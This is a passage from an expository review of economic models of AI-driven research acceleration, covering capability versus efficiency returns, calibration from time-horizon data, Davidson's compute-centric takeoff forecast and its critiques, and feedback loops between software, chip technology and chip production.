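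### Two kinds of progress in one model

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies this task-based approach to AI research. It divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. People can do every task, and AI's capability, α, is the share of them that AI can do. A company has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed amount of inference compute, Z. Multiplying Z by efficiency gives the company's AI labour, X, measured as the number of human researchers who could do the same work.

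The company divides people and compute among the tasks so as to get the most research done. If AI labour is plentiful, people work only on the tasks AI can't do, and research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This formula resembles the one that combined labour with experiment compute, but its two inputs are human and AI labour. If AI can do so many tasks that its labour is spread thinner than human labour, people also work on those tasks, and R is L + X.

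The table applies the formula with σ = 0.61, the model's central value. Research effort is relative to what the human staff would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 315 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

When AI can do half the research tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort less than sixfold. When AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing, because there isn't enough AI labour to make use of the increase. Research effort becomes very large only if both the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour increase.

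Two effects make the limits in the last column higher than readers might expect. First, if people only have to do a tenth of the tasks, they can put ten times as much work into each one. Second, because σ is above zero, abundant output on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage that remains. If σ were zero, only the first effect would remain, and the limit at 90 per cent would be 10 instead of 366.

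### Why neither can replace the other

The next step is to let both kinds of progress depend on the level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = cZA^η

The exponent μ describes how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks as AI improves, and η describes how quickly AI labour grows. (The simple model amounts to η = 1 and α = 1.)

Research effort can never exceed either of two limits. The first is the total supply of labour, L + X, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. The second is the most that research could achieve with unlimited AI labour, which is the last column of the table:

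L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) = L A^(μ/(1−σ))

In the law of motion, the growth rate of A is δR^λ A^(−β). For growth to keep accelerating, both limits on R have to rise fast enough to outweigh β. That gives two conditions:

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ / [(1 − σ)β] > 1

Efficiency returns are r applied to the compute needed to run AI researchers. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

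If efficiency returns are 2 and capability returns are 0.8, AI labour soon becomes abundant, but progress eventually slows however cheap that labour becomes. People still have to do the tasks AI can't do, and the share of those tasks shrinks too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

If the two numbers are swapped, AI becomes able to do one task after another, but the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks. However versatile the AI researchers are, their number grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress slows.

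In this model, AI never does every task, but progress can keep accelerating if the share left to humans shrinks quickly enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly find, using a model of the wider economy, that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, by contrast, growth explodes only once the last weak links are gone. Chan and colleagues accept that fast automation could overcome the bottleneck, but point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

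### From time horizons to automated work

Measuring capability directly would require a list of all AI research tasks and a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore estimates the speed of automation from time horizons.

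The conversion assumes that the time a skilled person needs for a task measures how hard it is for AI, and that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. It weights tasks by the hours they take, so the share of research that still needs people is the share of all working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon.

The paper also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of hours in tasks longer than h falls as a power of h:

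1 − α = S (h/h₀)^(−k)

Here h₀ is the task length at which the pattern begins, S is the share of hours spent on tasks longer than h₀, and k describes how quickly long tasks become rare. The paper sets h₀ at four hours and estimates k at 1.31. Doubling the horizon multiplies the human share by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work.

In the paper's sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74 per cent of the hours, so people would still have to do that share of the work if AI had a four-hour horizon. The formula gives a share of 30 per cent for an eight-hour horizon, 12 per cent for sixteen hours and 5 per cent for thirty-two.

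METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is 1.93 log points a year. Multiplying this rate by k implies that the human share shrinks by about 2.5 log points a year. But part of that decline comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing if compute stopped growing.

The paper removes it using an estimate of software progress from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in the same family have nearly the same algorithms, so the comparison shows how much extra compute alone lengthens the time horizon. They attributed the rest of the historical growth to better algorithms, which they estimated added 1.27 log points of effective compute a year. Physical training compute grew by 1.50 log points a year, so software's share of the growth in effective compute is 1.27/(1.27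 + 1.50), or 0.46. Their interval for algorithmic progress implies a share between 0.31 and 0.71. A separate estimate based on many benchmarks gives 0.52.

This correction removes the direct effect of larger training runs, but developers also had growing amounts of compute for the experiments that produced those better algorithms. In their forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of time horizons. The 1.27 doesn't depend on that assumption, but if it is even partly right, less than 46 per cent of the trend would continue if developers got no more chips.

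### What the calibration gives

The paper uses the ratio method for both kinds of returns. For efficiency, it gives 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, with the same headcount growth of 0.86 log points a year as the measure of effort, the calculation is

(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / [(1 − 0.61) × 0.86] ≈ 3.5

or 3.45 without rounding the inputs, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. By these estimates, doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the limit set by human tasks about elevenfold.

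Both central estimates meet their conditions, but the smaller one is so close to 1 that growth would accelerate only slightly. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research, adjusted for duplication, would raise the growth rate by about 5 per cent.

The intervals come from drawing the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of the draws, and both exceed 1 in about half. The median draw for capability returns is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45. This is mainly because most of the values the paper allows for k (0.52 to 1.87) and σ (0 to 0.83) are less favourable than the central values of 1.31 and 0.61. Capability's lead over efficiency is therefore smaller than a comparison of 3.45 with 1.07 suggests.

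Some changes to the inputs make little difference to the conclusion about capability. Using METR's slower trend for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every 196 days, lowers capability returns to about 2.3. Setting σ to zero lowers them to 1.35, and setting k to 0.52 lowers them to 1.37. But making both of these last two changes together lowers them to about 0.5, and human tasks would then stop the acceleration. σ is especially uncertain because nobody has estimated it for tasks within AI research. The value of 0.61 comes from GATE, a model of the economic effects of automation that uses data about labour and capital in general.

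### Fifteen long tasks

The estimate of k depends on only 15 tasks, the ones that took skilled people more than four hours. The paper uses the 96 of METR's 228 tasks that have completion times from skilled people, leaving out very short ones. Three quarters of these took less than 1.3 hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, whereas real research projects can last for months. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

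The sample's lack of long tasks probably makes the estimate of k too high. The estimate is one divided by the hours-weighted average of ln(length/4 hours). No task in the sample is longer than 18.5 hours, so that average can't exceed ln(18.5/4), or 1.53, and the estimate can't fall below 0.65, even if most real research consists of month-long projects.

The estimate of k also depends on where the tail is assumed to begin. Starting at one hour instead of four gives the k of 0.52, and starting at two hours gives 0.73. In a true Pareto tail, the starting point wouldn't matter. Two other datasets give higher values, but neither is a good match. Issues that open-source developers worked on give 1.87, but METR had asked them to choose issues that would take at most two hours. GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, gives 1.34, but the workers reported their own times.

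In January 2026, the longest time horizon in METR's table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. After two more doublings, a model's time horizon would exceed the longest task in the sample, and the claim that each further doubling automates another 60 per cent would be pure extrapolation.

### Benchmark tasks and real research

A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than research. They are clearly scoped, are scored automatically, and require little knowledge of a wider project. METR rates tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task has about three, while none has more than eight. Choosing a research direction, or working out why a large training run has failed, could be much harder for AI than a benchmark task of the same length.

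The conversion gives implausible results if taken literally. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes implies that it could already do about half of AI research. But Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in March 2026, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision.

This doesn't necessarily invalidate the calibration, which uses only the rate at which the human share shrinks. If every real task were ten times as long as its benchmark counterpart, AI would reach any given share later, but k would be the same. But the 60 per cent rule applies only to the tail of the distribution. If real tasks are much longer, today's models may still be in the main body, where each doubling of the horizon automates a smaller fraction of the work.

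Anthropic's figures allow a crude check on the rate. The share rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026, so the remainder shrank from 99 to 74 per cent. That is about 0.7 log points a year, compared with the 2.5 that the conversion implies, and using it would lower capability returns to about 1. This estimate covers only five months, and it probably understates capability because companies take time to hand over work that AI could already do. But it casts doubt on the finding that capability is comfortably fast enough.

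### Experiments and better-than-human judgement

This model uses compute only to run AI researchers and leaves out experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute would stop the loop. A rough way to gauge the importance of experiment compute is to count it as part of past research effort. Effort then grew by 1.15 log points a year instead of 0.86, which lowers efficiency returns to 0.80 and capability returns to about 2.6. At 0.80, efficiency would no longer meet its condition.

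A different omission could make the model too pessimistic. Capability is the share of human tasks that AI can do, so it can't rise above 100 per cent. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing which experiments to run, the model treats the improvement as extra efficiency on that one task. This could capture some of the benefit in principle, but the calibration leaves it out because the efficiency data measure only the fall in resources needed to reach a fixed score. A system with better judgement than any human researcher could achieve things that no such score records. Better judgement would also reduce the number of experiments needed. AI 2027 calls this kind of improvement research taste, and its forecast relies heavily on it.

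The model also doesn't cover what happens once AI can do every research task. The capability condition would then no longer apply, and acceleration would depend only on efficiency returns.

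## Models in which compute also grows

If r is slightly below 1, software progress on a fixed stock of chips eventually slows. Progress could still accelerate as chips become better and more numerous, and AI could eventually do much of the engineering this requires. But a model that includes chips has to include delays as well as returns.

### Distance divided by speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. The full study, *Takeoff speeds report*, defines "readily" to mean that organisations would profit from automating a task and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough compute to replace everyone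 who does the task. The forecast is therefore about what AI could do, and the economy might take much longer to use it.

Davidson calculated the time by dividing the increase in effective compute between the two levels by the rate at which effective compute grows. He assumed that, with enough compute, the methods of 2020 could have trained an AI capable of every cognitive task. His median estimate of the amount needed was 10^36 operations, about 300 billion times as many as in the largest training run he cited. The only effect of better software in this framework is to reduce the physical compute needed.

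Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks would need 10^32 operations, four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer than AI able to do all of them. The evidence for this gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20 to 100 per cent, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in people suggest one or two, but they don't account for the possibility that AI is much better at some tasks than at others, and so could automate a fifth of the work long before the rest. Davidson considered anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

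The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute equals software efficiency times computation per dollar times dollars spent. For spending, Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6 per cent of tasks, rather than deriving it from companies' profits. His companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, values that level of automation at about $3 trillion a year. The table shows what he expected people to achieve after the wake-up without help from AI.

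| Component | Source of growth | Growth after investors wake up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI chips in the largest run | Developers concentrate more chips on one run | About threefold a year, up to a cap |
| World spending on AI chips | New factories | Doubles about every 3 years |
| Computation per dollar | Hardware research, with r about 5 | Doubles about every 3 years at first, then faster |
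| Software efficiency | Software research, with r about 1.25 | Doubles about every 2.2 years |

Together these would increase effective compute about fivefold a year at first, and about 2.5-fold a year once the largest run could not use a bigger share of the chips. Crossing four orders of magnitude would take about eight years. Hardware progress starts slowly despite its high r because returns apply to cumulative research. If growth in annual spending on hardware research rises from 5 to 17 per cent, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10 per cent growth.

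Davidson then added partial automation. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in the economy and in both kinds of research. If AI does a share x of the tasks, output rises by at least a factor of 1/(1 − x), because people move to the rest. If AI labour is unlimited, the factor is 1/(1 − x)³, using Davidson's best guess for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equivalent to σ = 0.67. Automating half the tasks therefore raises output between 2-fold and 8-fold. A larger economy pays for more chips and faster research improves them, so AI can automate the next tasks sooner.

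Research includes some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Equipment does these tasks in hardware research, and compute for experiments does them in software research. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

His full simulation included further delays and gave a takeoff of about 12 years without AI automation. With automation, it gave about 5.

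### The three-year median

Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges he chose. His headline figure is the median among those that reach full automation by 2100. The last column uses a lower range for the compute needed for full automation, with a median of about 10^31 operations.

| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, whole economy | Software and hardware research | Whole economy, lower compute requirement |
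|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |

The median is shorter than the five years that Davidson's best guesses produce, for two reasons. He discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI in 2023 could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of research, which reduced the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow for research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so that AI is already speeding up research considerably when it reaches 20 per cent of the economy. Takeoff within research starts earlier and therefore takes longer.

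In Davidson's ranking, the compute needed for full automation affects the result most. If little is needed, the gap can't be very large, and the largest training run probably still uses a small share of the world's chips. Developers could then cross much of the gap within a year or two just by concentrating more chips on one run. The size of the gap ranks second, followed by the duplication parameter λ, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than other work.

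Takeoff in the simulations is continuous but steep. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.4 years for software and 2.7 years for computation per dollar. One year before full automation, these times are down to 0.2 and 0.3 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but is still too steep to ski down.

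Davidson's own probabilities differ from the simulated ones. He raised the chance of a takeoff in under a year by about 10 percentage points, mainly because a sudden advance could carry AI across a wide gap. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30 per cent in general, to allow for delays in putting AI to work and for tedious jobs such as gathering data. His companion post gives about a 25 per cent chance of a takeoff in under one year, 50 per cent in under three, and 80 per cent in under ten. He expected AI to go from human level at all cognitive tasks to far above it within another year, unless people deliberately slowed down.

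### What has changed since 2023

The forecast dates from June 2023, and several of its inputs are now out of date. Davidson deliberately assumed slow software progress, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, but the central estimate of the doubling time for pretraining is about eight months. He also assumed that human labour in software research was growing by about 20 per cent a year and would grow by 25 per cent a year after the wake-up, but OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. These corrections largely cancel in r, because faster software progress raises the numerator and faster labour growth raises the denominator. Davidson's r of 1.25 is not far from the 1.07 that more recent growth rates give.

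Davidson's model probably starts too slowly. Training compute has recently grown about 4.5-fold a year and pretraining efficiency about 2.7-fold, so effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year. At that pace, developers would cross four orders of magnitude in less than four years without any help from AI, which is half the time his simple calculation gives. However, spending can't grow that fast indefinitely.

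Investors also reacted early, with OpenAI's spending on compute growing about 3.7-fold a year when AI companies' revenue was a tiny fraction of $3 trillion. Investors respond to what they expect AI to be worth, which a trigger based on its current abilities can't capture.

Davidson's 5 per cent limit on how much research AI could already automate is also out of date. Anthropic rated AI's share of its research at 26 per cent in August 2026. That is one company's rating and a different measure from Davidson's, but new simulations would need a different limit. The two most important inputs, the effective compute needed for full automation and the width of the gap, are as uncertain as before because nobody has observed either.

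### A shortcut in the code

In Davidson's model, making the hardest tasks harder to automate surprisingly leads investors to start rapidly increasing their AI spending sooner. If full automation needs 10^39 operations instead of 10^36, while 20 per cent automation still needs 10^32, this increase starts about two and a half years earlier.

A critic traced this to the model's public code. The code calculates the compute needed to automate each share of tasks from the requirement for full automation and the size of the gap, using fixed proportions rather than separate estimates. Widening the gap above 20 per cent therefore also spreads out the tasks below 20 per cent and makes the easiest ones easier to automate. The table applies the formula to both cases.

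| Share of tasks | Operations needed, original inputs | Operations needed, hardest tasks made harder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The requirement for automating 5 per cent of tasks falls by a factor of about 12, even though there is no new information about those tasks. When the critic set the early requirements as fixed fractions of the 20 per cent requirement, the early milestones no longer changed, and takeoff with the harder final tasks took 11 years instead of about 8.6.

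Davidson told the critic that if tasks above 20 per cent are close together in difficulty, those below it probably are too. This is a sensible default, but the code applies it even for users who have reason to think otherwise. The code also makes the entire range below 20 per cent span only half as many orders of magnitude as the range above it, whereas Davidson himself thinks the gap between 1 and 20 per cent is at least roughly as wide as the gap between 20 and 100.

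The critic also disputed two of Davidson's general conclusions. One is that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner, because weaker systems arrive earlier and speed up research. This follows if only the gap in difficulty between partial and full automation changes. But if the last tasks are hard to automate, AI labour may also be a poor substitute for human labour in research. When the critic widened the gap, lowered the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and removed the option of using more thinking time in place of a larger training run, full automation came later.

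Davidson also concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard to achieve. He argued that AI progress was already fast and would probably speed up, so ten years of it would cross any moderate gap. In his simulations, he found it hard to produce a longer takeoff without setting the compute requirement to at least 10^38 operations. The critic described a slump that could occur even with a moderate compute requirement, if developers run short of good training data for the later tasks and investors pull back. Davidson's model has no data input and can't represent such a slump, so the simulations are weak evidence against a long takeoff.

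New tasks raise a similar problem. If automation creates work that AI can't yet do, automating every task that existed in 2020 is no longer full automation. Davidson suggested including the new tasks in the compute requirement. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on how long takeoff lasted, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

Davidson accepted some of these limitations in answers to a different reader. He called the lack of a model of companies' incentives a "significant weakness", since AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for much larger training runs. He also considered the omission of data costs a significant limitation. He was less worried about the assumption that displaced workers move to other tasks immediately. He argued that AI might eliminate truck driving but probably won't eliminate a whole job within AI research,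 and research has the largest effect on takeoff speed.

The dates of the early milestones depend partly on a choice made for programming convenience, so they are less reliable than the model's detail might suggest. The three-year median may still hold under a better treatment of the early tasks, and the criticism doesn't include an alternative estimate.

### Investment as a choice

In the same answers, Davidson mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investment would respond to future returns. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) replaces the wake-up with the choices of a hypothetical planner, who divides the economy's output among consumption, AI chips and the factories that make them, software and hardware research, and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the path that gives a representative household the greatest present value of consumption.

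The model has three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute. The second divides that compute between training and inference, which together determine what share of tasks AI can do and how much work it does on them. The third calculates economic output from AI, human labour and capital, and the planner reinvests part of this output in AI.

Because the planner looks ahead, investment can rise before AI has automated much. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how compute will translate into automation. Adjustment costs make it more expensive to expand capacity quickly than gradually, so the planner doesn't build everything at once. Other limits include energy, the heat that computation gives off, and resources such as land that investment can't increase. Users can choose whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model, or leave the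 workforce permanently.

Two optional features make the planner more realistic. The first makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation needs and lets it learn from results, which would tend to slow investment. The second makes the planner ignore part of the benefit of research, as real companies do because competitors and customers gain from discoveries without paying the discoverer. Without these features, the planner represents a society that foresees everything AI will bring and counts every benefit. Actual investors might build less than this planner, or too much in a rush to beat one another.

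In *Comments from Ryan*, the outside reviewer Greenblatt thought the model represented how AI earns money that then pays for more chip factories better than Davidson's did. He spent about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections.

Although *GATE* improves the treatment of investment, it omits data, uses a fixed list of tasks, and leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI. It also reduces software progress to one number, which can't show how much an innovation's benefit depends on scale. Epoch AI designed it as an interactive tool for comparing scenarios, so its results depend on the settings that users choose.

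### Better chips and more chips

Davidson used a return of 5 for hardware, four times his return for software. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) considered what that would mean once AI did all the work. They separated chip technology (research and design that improve chips) from chip production (manufacturing more chips). The probabilities in the table are their rough judgements and exclude human obstacles such as regulation.

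| Feedback loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it can sustain acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1, possibly a little higher | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1, perhaps about 4 | About 65% |
| Chip production | Above 1 | About 80% |

They derived the figure for chip technology from the historical r of about 5, which counts all the inputs to hardware research. If human thinking accounts for 60 per cent of those inputs, and AI increases only that part, r falls to 3. This step treats equipment the way the production function with σ = 1 treats experiment compute. They then doubled r to 6, because better chips allow a developer to train more capable AI researchers as well as run more of them, and lowered it to about 4 because improvements become harder to find. Some experts think the present way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits, which would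 reduce r further.

Chip production requires physical labour, so AI would need robots that could build chip factories and more robots. Twice as many robots could build twice as much, which gives an r of 1. Any improvement in the robots would raise r above 1. Scarce raw materials would lower it, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

Davidson and colleagues combine the loops by adding the loops' values of r and checking whether the total exceeds 1. They put the chance that software and chip technology together would accelerate at about 75 per cent, and the chance for all three loops at about 90 per cent. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration by itself would be about 83 per cent for two loops and 97 per cent for three. The published figures are lower because the same facts could weaken several loops at once. For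 example, greater intelligence may not help much in research that depends on physical tests.

These estimates concern only whether progress would accelerate, and progress can accelerate while remaining slow. Human population growth, for example, sped up over many centuries. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

Software is likely to be the fastest loop. Chip technology is slower because a better design has no effect until factories make it, and manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade or build a factory first. Chip production needs the most construction. Davidson guessed in 2023 that spending on AI chips would double about every three years, based on the time it takes to build a chip factory, the recent growth of the industry and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. If production started at that pace and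 each doubling took 20 per cent less time than the last, the first four doublings would still take almost nine years. Robots might build much faster than people, but nobody has measured by how much.

The feedback loop most likely to accelerate is therefore also likely to be the slowest at first. An early burst of progress would probably come from software. Chips would matter more if that progress slowed, or if takeoff lasted for years.

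### When the loops feed each other

Adding the values of r gives an exact result only if each technology helps every field equally. In a 2026 working paper, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derive a more general condition for a network of research fields. Progress in one field can raise research productivity in others, and higher economic output can pay for more research in all of them.

A simplified version extends the equation for one field. Let A_i be the level of technology in field i and g_i its growth rate. Then

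g_i = δ_i R_i^(λ_i) A_i^(−β_i)

Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in technology j raises research effort in field i by φ_ij per cent. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

d(ln g_i)/dt = β_i (m_i1 g_1 + m_i2 g_2 + … − g_i), where m_ij = r_i φ_ij

The feedback strength m_ij is the growth in field i that each percentage point of growth in field j can sustain. If the growth sustained by feedback from all the fields adds up to more than field i's current growth, growth in field i speeds up. With a single field and full automation, φ is 1 and growth speeds up if r > 1, as before.

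With several fields, the strengths form a matrix. Multiplying the current growth rates by this matrix gives the rates that they can sustain. For one mix of growth rates, the matrix multiplies every rate by the same factor, called its dominant eigenvalue. Progress accelerates if the eigenvalue exceeds 1, because every field can then sustain faster growth than it has, and slows if the eigenvalue is below 1.

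For example, take two fields, software and hardware, with these invented strengths:

| | From software | From hardware |
|---|---|---|
| To software | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To hardware | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Neither field can accelerate alone. If software grows 10 per cent a year, its own feedback can sustain only 7 per cent, then 4.9, and so on towards zero. Hardware falls from 10 per cent to 6 and then to 3.6. But if both grow 10 per cent a year and help each other, software can sustain 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 11 per cent, and hardware can sustain 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 per cent. From 11 and 10, the next rates are 11.7 and 10.4, and from those 12.4 and 10.9. The dominant eigenvalue is

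(0.7 + 0.6)/2 + √(0.05² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.05

so each round eventually raises both growth rates by about 5 per cent. A round has no fixed length. How long the increase takes in practice depends on the growth rates themselves, on λ and β in each field, and on delays such as the time needed to build a factory.

The result is sensitive to the strength of the links between the fields. If both cross-links were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the eigenvalue would be about 0.95 and progress would slow. The links also have to run both ways for progress to accelerate. If better software greatly improved chip design but better chips did nothing for software research, the eigenvalue would be only 0.7.

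Adding the values of r is equivalent to setting every φ to 1, so that progress in either field enlarges the AI workforce in both by the same proportion. If r is 0.7 in one field and 0.6 in the other, the eigenvalue would then be 1.3. The invented matrix gives a lower eigenvalue because each field benefits less from the other's progress than from its own.

### Small amounts of automation outside software

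In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other fields produces a singularity within six years. Since growth can't become infinite, the six years are better read as the time until growth becomes extremely fast.

A separate calculation shows why 5 per cent could matter. Suppose r is 5 for hardware and 0.96 for software, the estimate based on OpenAI's staff and compute. AI does all of the software research and 5 per cent of the hardware research. If σ between tasks is 1, doubling the AI workforce adds 0.05 doublings to hardware research effort, which produces 0.25 doublings of hardware performance. Better software and better chips both enlarge the AI workforce, so the two effects add up to 0.96 + 0.25 = 1.21. Because the total is above 1, software progress that would slow down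 on fixed chips accelerates as chips improve.

The calculation is generous in several ways. It uses the historical r of 5 without lowering it to account for approaching physical limits, and it assumes the world replaces old chips as soon as better ones exist. If σ is below 1, the part of hardware research done by humans would also hold back the rest as AI labour became abundant, unless AI took over more tasks quickly enough.

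Economic feedback could strengthen every link, but it adds delays because AI has to produce and sell something before the proceeds can pay for research. Researchers have little direct evidence on how strong any of these links are. Cunningham and colleagues' list of remaining work includes a model with separate software, hardware and data research, and an empirical estimate of the condition for acceleration with economic feedback.

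## Turning parameter ranges into probabilities

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so a single best guess can't show how likely acceleration is. Forecasters who want a probability usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a distribution for each uncertain parameter, draw one value from each, run the model with those values and record the outcome. After thousands of draws they count how often progress became, say, three times as fast. Davidson's 2023 forecast of takeoff speed used this procedure. More draws make the resulting probability more precise, but its accuracy still depends on the model and the chosen distributions.

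### Four uncertain inputs

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what happens at one company after AI takes over all of its research, assuming its stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Each run of the simulation draws values for four parameters.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
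| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | log-uniform |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 | uniform |
| Effect of extra parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | log-uniform |

A uniform distribution gives equal probability to ranges of equal width. The initial speed-up has a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so it is as likely to be between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32.

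The r in this table already includes a penalty for fixed compute. Davidson and Houlden combine labour and experiment compute with σ = 1 and equal weights, so doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^p, where p is half of λ (0.3 when λ = 0.6). They define r as p/β, which is half the usual ratio λ/β, but the threshold for acceleration is still r = 1.

"Full automation" could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden assume 30 AI systems for each researcher, equally capable and thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Five AI researchers guessed that this would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Software supplies half of that progress, so the mean corresponds to a tenfold speed-up of software. When the same five people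 estimated the sources of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. The production function gives a speed-up of about 15-fold, which is the product of two factors. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of their work overlaps. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no overlap and multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

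Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems would probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation. That correction is sensible, but nobody knows how large it should be.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

The central value of r begins with the estimate for image classifiers and passes through five adjustments.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Doublings of training efficiency per doubling of researchers, image classifiers | 1.4 |
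| More efficient training also makes AI more capable (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Work after pretraining brings further gains (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit new scales of hardware (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before 2030 (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

The final value is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The factor of 2 for capability is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Without this factor, the same steps would end at about 0.6. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of the two published doubling times for image classifiers, and neither study kept the hardware fixed.

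In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden count only improvements in the efficiency of running AI and get an r of about 1 to 2. They conclude that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without capability gains. But this calculation leaves out the three downward adjustments. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce the range to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for r above 1 on fixed chips therefore depends heavily on how much extra research a more capable AI does.

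### How far software could improve

The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as an intermediate marker. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. They assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations, so matching human learning would improve efficiency by four orders of magnitude. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

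They then list ways in which learning could become more efficient than it is in people.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of that size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better data | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3- to 10-fold |
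| A better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
| Better communication between AI systems | 3- to 10-fold |

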